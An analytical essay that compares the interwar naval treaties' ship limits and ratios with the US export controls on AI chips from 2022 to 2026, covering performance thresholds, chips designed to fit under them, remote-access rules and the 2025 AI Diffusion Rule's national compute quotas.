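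Japan replied that it opposed a qualitative limit without a quantitative one, as Hull (1937) reported in *The Secretary of State to the Minister in Switzerland (Wilson)*. The objection was reasonable, because if every ship is the same size and nobody limits the number, the country with the most shipyards can build the largest fleet. But Japan had just rejected the only quantitative limits on offer. It formally refused the gun limit on March 27, as the foreign secretary, Anthony Eden, told Parliament (Hansard, April 1937), and the maximum gun caliber went back to 16 inches for everyone.

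Japan's refusal came too late for Britain, which had asked for the 14-inch limit. Navy General Board explains that Britain had to order the guns for its 1937 ships by late 1936, before Japan had answered. Britain therefore built five battleships with 14-inch guns, while the Americans, on a slightly different schedule, could switch their *North Carolina* class to 16-inch guns.

### 45,000 tons and the *Yamato*

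According to Time, the treaty powers heard at the start of 1938 that Japan was building 46,000-ton battleships. On February 5 they asked Japan for information and assurances, and a week later it declined (Hansard, February 1938). In its reply (Papers Past), Japan said it was illogical to assume that a country was building oversized ships just because it wouldn't describe them. Japan offered to discuss quantitative limits instead.

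Talks under the escalator clause began on March 31. The Americans wanted at least 45,000 tons, and their first sketches for a faster battleship came to more than 49,000. Britain wanted about 40,000 because its dockyards could not take ships wider than 110 feet. On June 30 Britain, France and the United States agreed on 45,000 tons and kept the 16-inch gun limit. Alfred Duff Cooper, the minister responsible for the navy, told Parliament that this was more than Britain had wanted but the lowest figure the others would accept (Hansard, June 1938). Germany signed a similar protocol the same day, and Italy joined the main one in December (UK Parliament, *Protocol modifying the Treaty of the 25th March, 1936*).

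The clause worked in that the parties stayed together and had a new limit within five months of their first inquiry. But they didn't know what Japan was building, so they could not base the limit on it. British and American officials believed the new Japanese ships would displace at least 43,000 tons. Navy General Board gives the *Yamato* a standard displacement of over 69,000 tons, more than 50% above the new limit. The ship also carried 18.1-inch guns.

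Japan built the *Yamato* and its sister ship in great secrecy to keep foreign intelligence from learning how strong their guns and armor were, according to The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later*. Hoffman, a Marine Corps officer who taught history at the U.S. Naval Academy, points out in a 1991 article that the *Yamato* was not an example of cheating, though people often cite it as one. Japan laid the keel in 1937, after the treaties had expired. (He gives the displacement as 72,000 tons, which probably includes fuel.) The *Yamato* entered service in December 1941, seven years after Japan's notice, so the other navies had plenty of warning that Japan might exceed the old limits, but they did not know by how much.

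### Who the limits held back

A cap matters only to a country that would otherwise exceed it. Japan built close to its allowances, but the United States did not. By Hoffman's count, Congress authorized one carrier, 22 other surface ships and six submarines from 1923 to 1932. President Herbert Hoover requested no new ships. Battleships were the exception, because in 1930 the United States, Britain and Japan extended the building holiday through 1936 and cut their battle fleets to 15, 15 and 9 ships.

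| Date | What is counted | United States | Japan | Japan as a share of the United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1922 | Capital ships (tons) | 525,850 | 301,320 | 57% |
| 1927 | Modern cruisers, built or building (tons) | 155,000 | 214,000 | 138% |
| Early 1930s | Battleships | 15 | 9 | 60% |
| 1936 | Aircraft carriers (tons) | under 85,000 | 79,000 | over 90% |

In battleships, the balance stayed about where the negotiators had put it. StrategyPage's *An Overlooked Angle on the Naval Arms Limitation Treaties* calculates that in the early 1930s the American fleet could fire 173 percent of the Japanese fleet's weight of shell, which puts Japan at 58 percent of the American figure. In carriers, Japan was entitled to 60 percent of the American tonnage but had nearly as much as the United States without breaking its limit, because the United States was more than 50,000 tons below its own. The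 cruiser and carrier figures are Hoffman's.

Roosevelt began to close the gap in 1933 by paying for warships out of economic recovery funds. In 1934 Congress passed the Vinson-Trammell Act to bring the navy up to treaty strength. Time reported that the building program would take seven years, cost $750 million to $1 billion, and provide one carrier, 65 destroyers totaling 99,200 tons, and 30 submarines totaling 35,530 tons. The destroyers and submarines made up about two-thirds of the tonnage the 1930 treaty allowed the United States in those classes, which shows how far behind it had fallen in modern ships.

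*An Analysis of the Causal Factors* (Barrett, 2005) found that the fleet grew from 190 warships in 1932 to about 345 in December 1941. Another 344 were then under construction. In the 1920s, governments wanted to spend less on warships because they thought thrift would bring prosperity. By the mid-1930s they saw shipbuilding as a way to create jobs, so one of the strongest motives for naval limits had disappeared.

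### The money saved

According to the U.S. Naval Institute, historians now generally agree that the treaties reduced defense spending and improved international relations for a time. The best evidence is that after Britain started the two battleships it was allowed, the three largest navies laid down no more capital ships until 1937. Before the Washington treaty, Japan's naval budget had risen from 85 million yen in 1915 to 484 million in 1921, almost a third of all government spending.

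But all three governments were already looking for a way to stop building before the conference met. In August 1919 the British cabinet decided to halt warship construction and told the armed forces to assume there would be no great war for ten years. Congress rejected Wilson's second building program and slowed the first. Kato Tomosaburo said there was no chance of completing the program he had designed for Japan, and that he wanted to scrap it when he could. If the four planned British ships really were a bluff, Britain saved nothing by canceling them. Winston Churchill argued in the late 1920s that the real limits on navies were reason and lack of money, and that treaties were welcome but not necessary.

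Churchill's argument overlooks the problem Hughes had described in 1921, that no country wanted to stop while its rivals kept building. Harding had told a journalist privately that if the others refused his offer, the United States would join the race. Some of the American ships were nearly finished, and he wanted to complete the six battlecruisers. Without an agreement, each country would probably have completed at least some of its ships and cited its rivals' ships when asking for money. The treaty probably saved a good deal, though much less than the full cost of every ship on the lists. Nobody can reliably estimate the saving, because the budgets don't show what governments would have spent without the treaty.

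Budget limits could also restrain a navy without a treaty, as long as someone in the government was willing to enforce them. Japan's finance minister, Takahashi Korekiyo, said he would resist higher naval spending even if Japan left the treaties. Rebel soldiers murdered him on February 26, 1936, six weeks after Japan walked out of the London naval conference.

### Did the treaties weaken Britain and the United States?

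American critics complained that their country had given up a winning position in 1922. Hoffman answers that without a treaty Japan would have had 55 percent of American capital-ship strength, not much less than the 60 percent the treaty allowed it.

That answer depends on whether Congress would have finished the ships under construction, as Hughes's figures show. If both countries had kept every ship he asked them to give up and finished the incomplete ones, the United States would have had 1,346,390 tons and Japan 748,628, or 56 percent as much, which is close to Hoffman's number. In that case, the treaty slightly weakened the United States relative to Japan. But if Congress had abandoned the unfinished ships while Japan completed its own, the American total would have been 728,390 tons, slightly less than Japan's, so the treaty preserved the American lead. We can only guess what Congress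 would have done if the conference had failed, though it was inclined to make cuts.

Another complaint is that the treaties discouraged Britain and the United States from building even the ships they were allowed. Costlow argues that Congress hesitated to pay for ships that the next conference might scrap, and he quotes a study that found it "inexpedient" for the British navy to ask for more carriers while politicians hoped for further reductions. Naval Gazing argues that the limits had the opposite effect in the Depression, because they gave admirals a target to show their governments, which protected navies from the worst cuts. The Vinson-Trammell Act supports this view, since Congress used treaty strength as its goal. Both effects could have been real, with the first stronger in the 1920s and the second after 1933.

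Hoffman's strongest evidence is the American cruiser program. The treaty put no limit on the number of cruisers before 1930, yet Congress authorized few of them, which is hard to blame on the treaty. The limits did hold Britain back in battleships. Its admirals objected when their government tried to extend the building holiday again in 1935. When Britain wanted more battleships in 1937, the bottleneck was the time it took to make heavy guns, and planners considered reusing four turrets built during the First World War. Fifteen years with few orders for such guns probably contributed to the delay.

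The naval historian John Maurer, quoted by Costlow, makes the most serious charge, which concerns the years after Japan gave notice. He calls it a strategic blunder that Britain and the United States tried to preserve the system in the 1930s instead of treating its failure as an alarm. Maurer and Maurer add that Roosevelt held back at first even after the walkout, hoping that American restraint would bring Japan back to negotiations. Japanese naval leaders had concluded that American wealth would matter little if American politicians lacked the will to build.

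A Japanese government document from September 1941 partly supports this. It warned that the American navy would surpass Japan's after the following autumn, and that Japan would then have to surrender without a fight. Japan's leaders therefore saw a reason to attack soon. But the document also shows them reacting to American rearmament. If the United States had started rearming in 1935, it might have deterred Japan, or Japan might have felt the same pressure to attack a few years earlier, with a weaker fleet. Fleet statistics can't show which would have happened. In any case, Maurer criticizes what Britain and the United States did once the treaty was ending more than he criticizes the limits agreed in 1922.

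### Competition that moved, and moved back

Costlow also argues that the treaty shifted competition into ships it did not limit. He cites Asada, who found that Japan meant its heavy cruisers to substitute for battleships. Competition did shift to cruisers, though that race was much cheaper.

In 1930 and 1931, Hoffman reports, Japanese naval building programs fell to their lowest level since the war. That is not what one would expect if the treaty had merely redirected the same effort, because limiting cruisers in 1930 should then have pushed Japan's spending somewhere else. But it doesn't prove the limits worked, because the Depression had begun and the government in Tokyo wanted to save money.

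The navies' requests as the limits were ending are more revealing. According to Hoffman, the American navy sought seven battleships and one carrier in 1934, and always requested more battleships than carriers after that. Britain planned ten new battleships by 1941. The navies had wanted battleships all along, so the treaty had denied them ships they valued for more than a decade, and cruisers had been a second choice. Hoffman thinks the navies also built more carriers than they would have without the treaty.

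### A product of good relations?

Another view is that the treaty had little effect of its own, because governments signed it when they already wanted to cut their navies and left when they no longer did. Costlow's first lesson is that arms control usually ratifies decisions that states have already made. The timing fits this view, since the treaty followed a period of budget cuts and ended after Japan had seized Manchuria and left the League of Nations.

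Relations in the 1920s were mixed, however. Japan's armed forces named the United States as their main enemy six months before the treaty took effect, and even Kato Tomosaburo defended the ratio as a way to restrain a stronger rival. Japan complied for years because its civilian governments and some of its admirals thought it gained more from the limits than it gave up, and it left after the officers who disagreed took control of the navy.

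Costlow's first lesson is also hard to reconcile with his last, that arms control can hold back a country that ought to be rearming. If the treaty only recorded what governments wanted anyway, it could not have weakened them. Both lessons can be true if the limits reflected the politics of 1922 and still bound governments in the mid-1930s, after those politics had changed. Japan's navy had opposed renewing the limits since 1930, and its designers started on the *Yamato* in 1934, but its shipyard did not lay the keel until 1937. The treaties caused some of that delay too, though designing a battleship of that size would have taken a few years anyway.

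## US export limits on AI chips and the chips built to fit them

In October 2022 the United States set numerical limits on the capabilities of the AI chips that companies could sell to China without a license. The limits apply to each chip, much as the 1922 treaty capped the size of each ship. But the naval powers agreed to limit themselves as well as one another, while the United States wrote the chip rules alone to restrict a rival. China never agreed to the rules, got nothing in return and has no duty to observe them, so smuggling a chip into China violates American law but no Chinese commitment.

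The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security writes the rules. It claims authority over chips made in Taiwan as well as American ones, because the factories there use American software and equipment. In 2023 the bureau said it would submit the controls to the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinates export controls. The group decides by consensus and Russia is a member, so adoption was never likely. But the United States can change the limits without anyone's consent, and has done so repeatedly.

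### Speed and links

The first version, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), covered a chip only if it met two thresholds. The chip's operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it handled, had to be at least 4,800. According to ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022), the chip also had to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) or more, counting both directions, or be "programmable to have" that speed. A seller therefore couldn't avoid the controls by slowing the links with a software setting that the buyer could change back.

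The links between chips matter because a large model doesn't fit on one chip. Engineers split the training work among thousands of chips, which constantly pass results to one another, and chips with slow links spend more time waiting.

Both limits were very close to the specifications of Nvidia's A100, then a standard chip for AI training, which scored 4,992 and had links of exactly 600 GB/s. The delegates at Washington had likewise taken their cruiser limit from an existing ship. A chip needed a license only if it reached both limits, so Nvidia could comply by keeping a chip below either one. Within weeks it was offering Chinese customers the A800, an A100 with its links slowed to 400 GB/s. In 2023 it added the H800, a version of the H100 with links of 400 GB/s instead of 900. Both chips did arithmetic for AI work as fast as the originals.

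The Chinese company DeepSeek showed how much engineers could do with such chips. According to its technical report, it trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s in about two months. It assigned 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip to moving data. Any large cluster needs some units for this, so compensating for the slow links took at most about 15 percent of them.

The US government had already reached a similar conclusion a year after the first rule, when the Bureau of Industry and Security acknowledged in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that some chips outside the limits offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability."

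### Total processing performance and performance density

The 2023 rule took effect on November 17 of that year. As the National Law Review (2023) explains, it dropped the link test, so a chip could now need a license for its arithmetic alone. The bureau also tidied up the arithmetic measure, because companies had complained that there were several ways to calculate it, and named it total processing performance (TPP):

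TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

A multiply-accumulate, or MAC, multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. Neural networks repeat this step more than any other. MacTOPS is a chip's theoretical peak rate of MACs, in trillions per second. The factor of 2 is there because the industry usually counts the multiplication and the addition as separate operations.

Multiplying by the bit length puts different kinds of arithmetic on one scale, since a chip can typically do twice as many operations a second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. In the rule's example, 600 trillion operations a second at 8 bits and 300 trillion at 16 bits both score 4,800. If a chip's score varies with the bit length, the highest score counts. Makers can't inflate or deflate the result much, because the rule uses the highest speed they advertise but ignores the extra speed that some chips gain by skipping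 zeros.

The H100 can perform 989.5 trillion operations a second at 16 bits, or 494.75 trillion multiply-accumulates. Its TPP is therefore 2 × 494.75 × 16, or 15,832, more than three times the limit.

The bureau worried that a buyer could get around a limit on single chips by buying more of them. Three chips rated 1,600 have the same total as one rated 4,800. It therefore added a second measure, performance density, which is TPP divided by the area in square millimeters of the chip's advanced silicon. A small chip with a high density is a good building block for a large cluster. For chips designed or marketed for data centers, the two measures combined like this:

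| TPP | Performance density | Sale to China |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | License, normally refused |
| 1,600 to 4,800 | 5.92 or more | License, normally refused |
| 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 | Advance notice and a 25-day review |
| 1,600 to 2,400 | 3.2 to 5.92 | Advance notice and a 25-day review |
| Anything else | | No license under this rule |

The density test makes it expensive to design a chip that fits the limits. A company selling a chip rated just under 4,800 without notifying the US government would have to spread it over more than 3,000 square millimeters of silicon. Chip factories can print only about 850 square millimeters at a time, so the chip would need at least four large pieces of silicon. For a chip rated just under 2,400, the minimum is 750 square millimeters, which fits on a single piece.

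The rule exempted chips for gaming and other consumer uses below a TPP of 4,800 and required only notice for those above it. It also covered many more countries, because the bureau had found Chinese companies buying chips through foreign subsidiaries and third countries. The bureau would generally approve licenses for countries not under an American arms embargo, unless the buyer had its headquarters in a country that was.

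### The H20

Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, can perform 148 trillion operations a second at 16 bits. This gives it a TPP of 148 × 16, or 2,368, just under the 2,400 threshold. Its die is 814 square millimeters, the same as the H100's, but it performs 85 percent fewer operations a second. Its performance density is 2.9, below the 3.2 threshold.

Nvidia cut nothing else from the H20. The rule no longer limited the speed of links between chips, so Nvidia restored the full 900 GB/s, which it had reduced for the H800. The rule didn't limit memory either, and the H20's memory was faster than the H100's.

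| Chip | TPP | Links (GB/s) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | about 2,000 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | about 2,000 |
| H100 | 15,832 | 900 | 3,350 |
| H800 | 15,832 | 400 | 3,350 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 4,000 |
| H200 | 15,832 | 900 | 4,800 |

Memory bandwidth is the speed at which a chip can read its memory, and it matters most for running a finished model. A language model writes one token at a time, and for each token the chip must read every parameter from memory but does little arithmetic with it. If a 70-billion-parameter model stores each parameter in one byte, the chip must read 70 gigabytes per token. An H20 could do that about 57 times a second and an H100 about 48 times, so the H20 is faster at answering a single user, even though it has only 15 percent of the H100's total processing performance (TPP).

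A chip that serves many users at once can read the parameters once and use them for everybody. Arithmetic then limits its speed, and by the same simple calculation the H100 overtakes the H20 at a little over 40 simultaneous users. In training, where chips process huge batches of text, the H100 is up to 6.7 times as fast. So the 2023 rule had held back the training of new models in China much more than their use. This difference mattered more as companies began to build models that "reason" by writing thousands of tokens before they answer, which takes a lot of inference.

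### From the H20 to the H200

In April 2025 the Commerce Department told Nvidia that it would need a license to sell the H20 to China, but left the TPP limits unchanged. By Nvidia's account to investors, the requirement covered the H20 and any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, link speed or a combination of the two. The requirement thus restored link speed as a criterion and added memory bandwidth for the first time. Nvidia expected to lose up to $5.5 billion on inventory and orders.

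The US government reversed itself within three months. In July, Nvidia said officials had assured it they would grant the licenses, and in August it agreed to pay the government 15 percent of its revenue from H20 sales in China. By then, Chinese regulators had summoned the company over alleged security risks in the chip and were discouraging Chinese firms from buying it.

On December 8, 2025, President Donald Trump went further and announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, an H100 with more and faster memory. The government would take 25 percent, according to JD Supra. A forum post, *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA's H200 chips to China*, calls the H200 six times as powerful as the H20. That is about right for arithmetic speed, but the H200's memory is only a fifth faster than the H20's.

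The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into effect on January 15. Exports to China of chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more still need a license. But if the TPP is under 21,000 and the memory bandwidth is under 6,500 GB/s, officials now consider each application on its merits instead of presuming they will refuse it. Introl's *BIS Reverses Course* lists AMD's rival chip, the MI325X, at a TPP of 20,800, so the new limit is again just above an existing product. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau, defended the change by arguing that "export controls should evolve with changes in technology" (quoted in ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*).

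Unlike the earlier rules, this one applies only to chips that were already on sale in the United States when the bureau published it, which should stop companies from designing new chips to fit it. It also requires an independent American laboratory to test samples from every shipment before export. The naval treaties had no comparable testing, but the laboratory checks only what the seller ships, not what the buyer already has.

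The seller must also certify that exports won't delay orders from American customers or take up factory capacity those customers need. It may ship to China no more than half as many units of a product as it has shipped to customers in the United States. If it has shipped a million H200s to US customers, it can ship up to 500,000 to China.

This last condition is the closest the chip rules come to a ratio. Like the 1935 agreement in which Britain let Germany have up to 35 percent of British naval tonnage, it sets a proportion without fixing a total. But it applies to each product separately, so it doesn't fix the balance of computing power between the two countries. As American customers move on to newer chips that China can't buy, their purchases don't raise China's allowance of the old ones.

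### Rented chips

A Chinese company can use chips it does not own by renting time on machines in another country over the internet. Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces the legal position to an opinion of January 2009, in which the Bureau of Industry and Security held that its regulations did not cover providing computing capacity through the cloud, a position it confirmed in 2014. The chip rules could therefore stop a company from shipping an H100 to Shanghai, but not from renting a customer there time on one in Malaysia.

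The bureau had known about the gap for years. A commenter on the 2022 rule pointed it out, and the bureau replied in 2023 that it shared the concern and was considering what to do. In the meantime it relied on rules about who owned the chips. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) describes guidance of May 31, 2026, which confirmed that a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary needs a license wherever it is located. The guidance didn't affect Chinese companies that rented chips from a foreign owner.

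A rule on remote access took effect on November 19, 2026. Anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips now needs a license if they know that a data center will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or another embargoed country. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule was meant to treat remote access more like physical shipments.

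Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12,000,000 TPP in total, which equals 758 H100s. Unlike the earlier limits, which rate each chip, this one applies to the combined performance of many chips. The 6.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP training run that 10,000 H100s could finish in 18 days would take 758 of them about eight months. So the threshold would not stop a patient customer from training a fairly large model, but it does rule out training anything near the frontier without a license.

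The total covers a single data center or a group of "linked" ones, which share work over a network as if they were one site. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the computing power that serves Chinese customers from the rest. If that becomes common, companies will be arranging their data centers to stay below a threshold, as they did with their chips. A customer might also rent from several unconnected operators and stay below the threshold at each, though a regulator could see that as evasion.

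Data centers that already provide more than the threshold have 90 days to get a license. After a chip is sold, its owner also needs a license to switch to serving Chinese customers above the threshold. Because buyers might pass chips on, the bureau added license requirements for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. The same rule formally removed most of the national chip quotas of January 2025, which the government had never enforced.

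### Have the limits worked?

The United States has several times as much AI computing power as China. It is unclear how much of that gap is due to the export limits, because American technology companies would probably have spent more on data centers than Chinese ones anyway.

Statements from Chinese laboratories are better evidence, especially when the laboratories admit a weakness. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told a Chinese interviewer in July 2024 that the ban on advanced chips was his company's problem and that money never had been. The H20 was already on sale, so it evidently did not meet DeepSeek's needs. Liang may have had reasons to exaggerate, such as winning support from the Chinese government, but few company heads volunteer that they are short of something their rivals have.

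Chinese production had not filled the gap by 2025. In June of that year, Kessler told Congress that Huawei, the leading Chinese maker of AI chips, could make at most 200,000 of its Ascend chips in 2025. American controls on chipmaking machines contributed to this shortfall, so it can't be attributed to the limits on chips alone. The United States has also tried to restrict the Ascend itself. In May 2025, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*, the bureau warned that using certain Ascend models could violate American export rules. Few Chinese companies are likely to have complied.

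The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because outsiders know little about the trade. If the median is right, smugglers supplied about 70 percent as many chips in 2024 as Huawei could make in 2025, and many of the smuggled chips were probably better than Huawei's.

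Critics argue that the limits mainly redirect effort. After the 2022 rule, some companies warned the bureau that foreign manufacturers would design American parts out of their products, and a member of Congress relayed a constituent's prediction that Chinese goods would replace American ones. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, called the controls a failure in May 2025 and said his company's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 percent to 50 percent in four years. He had an obvious interest in selling more chips, but Nvidia did lose share, and at least some of the customers it lost were now funding Huawei's next generation of chips.

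The history of the rules partly supports the critics. Each version left gaps that Chinese buyers used. They bought chips with slower links, then chips with little computing power but fast memory, and throughout they also used foreign subsidiaries and rented machines. But these substitutes were usually worse. An H20 uses nearly as much silicon as an H100 but trains models at a fraction of the speed, and a company that rents abroad depends on a provider that the United States can regulate. The rules therefore pushed Chinese companies toward less efficient options, although this effect was smaller than intended.

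## The 2025 AI Diffusion Rule: national quotas of computing power

The 2022 and 2023 chip limits were qualitative, since they applied to each chip separately. On January 13, 2025, a week before President Joe Biden left office, the Commerce Department added a quantitative limit. Its AI Diffusion Rule gave most countries a quota for the total computing power of the advanced chips they could import through 2027. No government has come closer to assigning countries shares of compute. But no company had to obey the quotas, so the episode is evidence of how a government might design them and how others would react, but not of what effect they would have had.

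### Three groups of countries

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) required a license to export advanced AI chips to any country, with exceptions. It sorted countries into three groups.

The top tier consisted of the United States and eighteen partners: Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, South Korea, Taiwan, Britain and eleven other European countries. Companies there could generally import unlimited chips without a license after certifying that they would follow certain conditions. The bottom tier consisted of Macau and 22 countries under an American arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. The bureau continued to refuse most sales to them.

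The remaining countries, about 150 according to *The Final Countdown* (Zipp, 2025), were in the middle tier. They included India, Brazil, Israel, Singapore and Switzerland, as well as 17 of the 27 members of the European Union and 19 of the 32 members of NATO. Treatment depended on where a company was headquartered as well as where its data center was located, so a Polish company building a data center in Germany was not treated like a German one.

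### The quota and the larger allowances beside it

Each middle-group country could import chips with a combined total processing performance (TPP) of 790 million from 2025 to 2027. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so the quota was equivalent to about 49,900 H100s. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) rounds this to 50,000 advanced chips. Because the bureau counted TPP and not chips, a country that bought newer models would have reached its quota with fewer of them. Officials would normally approve license applications until a country reached its quota, and refuse them after that. Chips imported before 2025 did not count toward the quota.

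Small orders were exempt. According to the copy of the regulation in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*, one buyer could import 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, without a license. Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules* notes that these chips did not count toward the national quota. The exemption applied to the parent company, so a buyer couldn't get more by ordering through subsidiaries. But thirty unrelated companies could have imported 51,000 H100s in one year, more than their country's three-year quota. Anthropic, which supported the rule, asked the government in April 2025 to lower the exemption limit because smugglers might exploit it.

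Large buyers could apply for approval as a "validated end user" in a particular country. An approved company got its own allowance, separate from the country's.

| Allowance | TPP | In H100s |
|---|---|---|
| One buyer, per year, without a license | 26,900,000 | 1,700 |
| One middle-group country, 2025 to 2027 | 790,000,000 | 49,900 |
| The same country, if its government gave assurances | up to 1,580,000,000 | 99,800 |
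| One approved company in one country, early 2025 | 633,000,000 | 40,000 |
| The same company, 2027 | 5,064,000,000 | 319,900 |

By 2027, one approved company could have had more than six times as many chips as the quota for the country it operated in. In practice, the national quota restricted buyers that the United States had not approved, and the bureau said it wanted the quotas to encourage companies to seek approval.

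To be approved, a company had to have no ties to the Chinese military and could not depend on advanced AI chips from Chinese suppliers. It had to protect its data centers with round-the-clock patrols or an intrusion detection system, and its server areas could not have windows. Twice a year it had to report how many chips it had, and it had to let American officials review its records on site. These requirements went much further than those of the naval treaties, which had only required governments to notify one another of their ships. However, the information collected under the chip rule went only to Washington.

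Companies headquartered in the top group could get one approval for data centers in any country that was not under embargo. They had no fixed allowance, but they could place at most 25 percent of their total AI computing power outside the top group, and at most 7 percent in any one country outside it. American companies also had to keep at least half in the United States. An American company with a million H100s would have had to keep at least 500,000 at home and could have put up to 250,000 in the middle group, including up to 70,000 in Malaysia. The chips in Malaysia would not have counted against that country's quota.

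The percentages resemble a naval ratio more closely than the quotas do. For every three chips such a company installed in the top group, it could install one in the middle group, no matter how many it owned.

### Whom the quota would have held back

If 150 countries had each used their full quota, they would have imported the equivalent of 7.5 million H100s, more than half the number of AI chips that CSIS counts in the United States. The quotas therefore did little to limit the group as a whole, but they mattered to the few countries where companies were planning very large data centers. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* points to Malaysia, which was on course to have the world's third-largest data center industry by 2026, and to India, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia and Singapore.

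The bureau said that middle-group countries could still develop any AI model short of the frontier, but by the standards of early 2025, the quota was large enough to train a frontier model. The rule required a license to export the parameters of the most advanced closed models, those trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. A laboratory using its country's full quota of 50,000 H100s at 40 percent of their peak speed would have reached 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in about two months.

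The national quota stayed the same through 2027, although the bureau wrote that leading developers were scaling up their models several times over each year. A country held to its quota would therefore have fallen further behind every year. The bureau evidently understood this, because it let the allowance for approved companies grow eightfold over the same period. It also provided for the threshold on model parameters to rise as developers published better open models. The Washington treaty had no comparable automatic adjustments.

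### Compared with the tonnage ratio

The five naval powers bargained over their shares in 1922, whereas in 2025 the United States assigned shares to other countries and set none for itself. Officials from several American departments worked on the rule for about a year, and the Bureau of Industry and Security formally asked for public comments only once the rule was in effect.

Unlike Hughes, who had started from existing strength, the bureau gave every middle-group country the same quota. India, with more than 1.4 billion people, got as much as Malta, with little more than half a million. Within the middle group, the equal quotas were closer to the common upper limit that Japan proposed in 1934 than to 5:5:3.

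A country's group depended on trust. The bureau said that governments in the top group had taken steps to stop chips from being passed on, and that their countries had "an ecosystem" in which companies would use advanced AI to advance shared security interests. The second test is vague enough to justify almost any list, and a country in the middle group would find it hard to show that it had met the test.

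Japan accepted 60 percent of American capital-ship tonnage in return for a limit on the American fleet and a freeze on American bases in the western Pacific. The United States offered the middle-group countries access to American chips but no limit on its own computing power. The value of that access depended on the export rules each country already faced. Since 2023, sellers had needed a license to ship these chips to Saudi Arabia or the United Arab Emirates, so a quota with near-automatic approval might have made supplies more predictable. Poland and India had faced no such requirement, so the quota was a new restriction for them.

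The White House said that a middle-group government could double its quota by making an agreement with Washington to align its export controls, clean energy and technology security policies with those of the United States. The bureau also required such an agreement before it would approve companies from the middle group. In one respect this was more flexible than the naval treaty, under which Japan needed the consent of all the other powers to get a higher share. But either side could cancel the agreement, and the bureau could then withdraw the approvals, so a country's computing supply would have depended on staying on good terms with the United States.

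### Objections and the case for the rule

The European Commission objected on the day of the announcement. Two of its members, Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič, said they were concerned about limits on some EU countries and called the EU an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. Poland's government also complained. The grouping was especially awkward for the EU because goods move freely between its member states. A company in Germany can normally send a computer to Warsaw without a customs check, but under the American rule this would have been a re-export that might need a license.

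Nvidia, which had the most sales to lose, called the rule "misguided" and said it would weaken American competitiveness without improving security. Oracle, a cloud company that was planning a large investment in Malaysia, attacked the rule before the government published it. In February 2025, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, asked the Trump administration to keep the security standards for data centers but drop the limits on quantity. Microsoft could afford to meet those standards more easily than most of its smaller competitors, but its request also suggests that it found the quotas harder to accept than the security standards.

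Companies and analysts warned that customers would turn to China. CSIS argued that the quotas gave middle-group countries a reason to build on open-source AI, much of it Chinese, and so might help create the rival industry that the rule was meant to prevent. This is plausible for software, which anyone can download, but was less so for chips in 2025 because Huawei's output was limited.

Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, defended the rule as a way to keep the most advanced AI from adversaries while sharing its benefits with partners, in a statement quoted in Clifford Chance's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). The bureau's main evidence was the earlier Chinese purchases through foreign subsidiaries. It also argued that if the largest clusters and most advanced models spread abroad in stages, developers would have time to understand the risks of each generation and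 prepare protections. The quotas limited who could own large numbers of chips, and the bureau pointed out that people anywhere could still use American models over the internet.

Smuggling, though a real problem, doesn't explain why Portugal and Switzerland needed quotas and Spain didn't. SemiAnalysis' *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls* argues that the controls were justified if AI would soon decide whether the United States or China led the world, but would mostly hurt American companies if AI took much longer to affect the economy.

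### Dropped in 2025, repealed in 2026

On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind and replace the rule. According to Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls*, the administration said the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged diplomatic relations. The Commerce Department complained in particular that the rule had downgraded dozens of countries to second-tier status, the same argument about rank that the middle group had made.

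At first, individual deals took the place of quotas. While President Trump was visiting the Gulf that week, Reuters reported a preliminary agreement to let the United Arab Emirates import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year. The Diffusion Rule would have allowed the country 50,000 over three years, not counting small orders or purchases by approved companies.

The announcement did not repeal the rule, though people often say it did. On May 12, 2026, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, decided that the order not to enforce the rule was also a rule, and that the Commerce Department should have submitted it to Congress. The law firm Pillsbury concluded that the Diffusion Rule was still legally in effect and advised exporters to keep checking their sales against it. On June 8 the federal regulations still contained the 790 million TPP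 quota, just below the terms for selling H200s to China that the bureau had added in January (eCFR, *Regional stability*, 2026).

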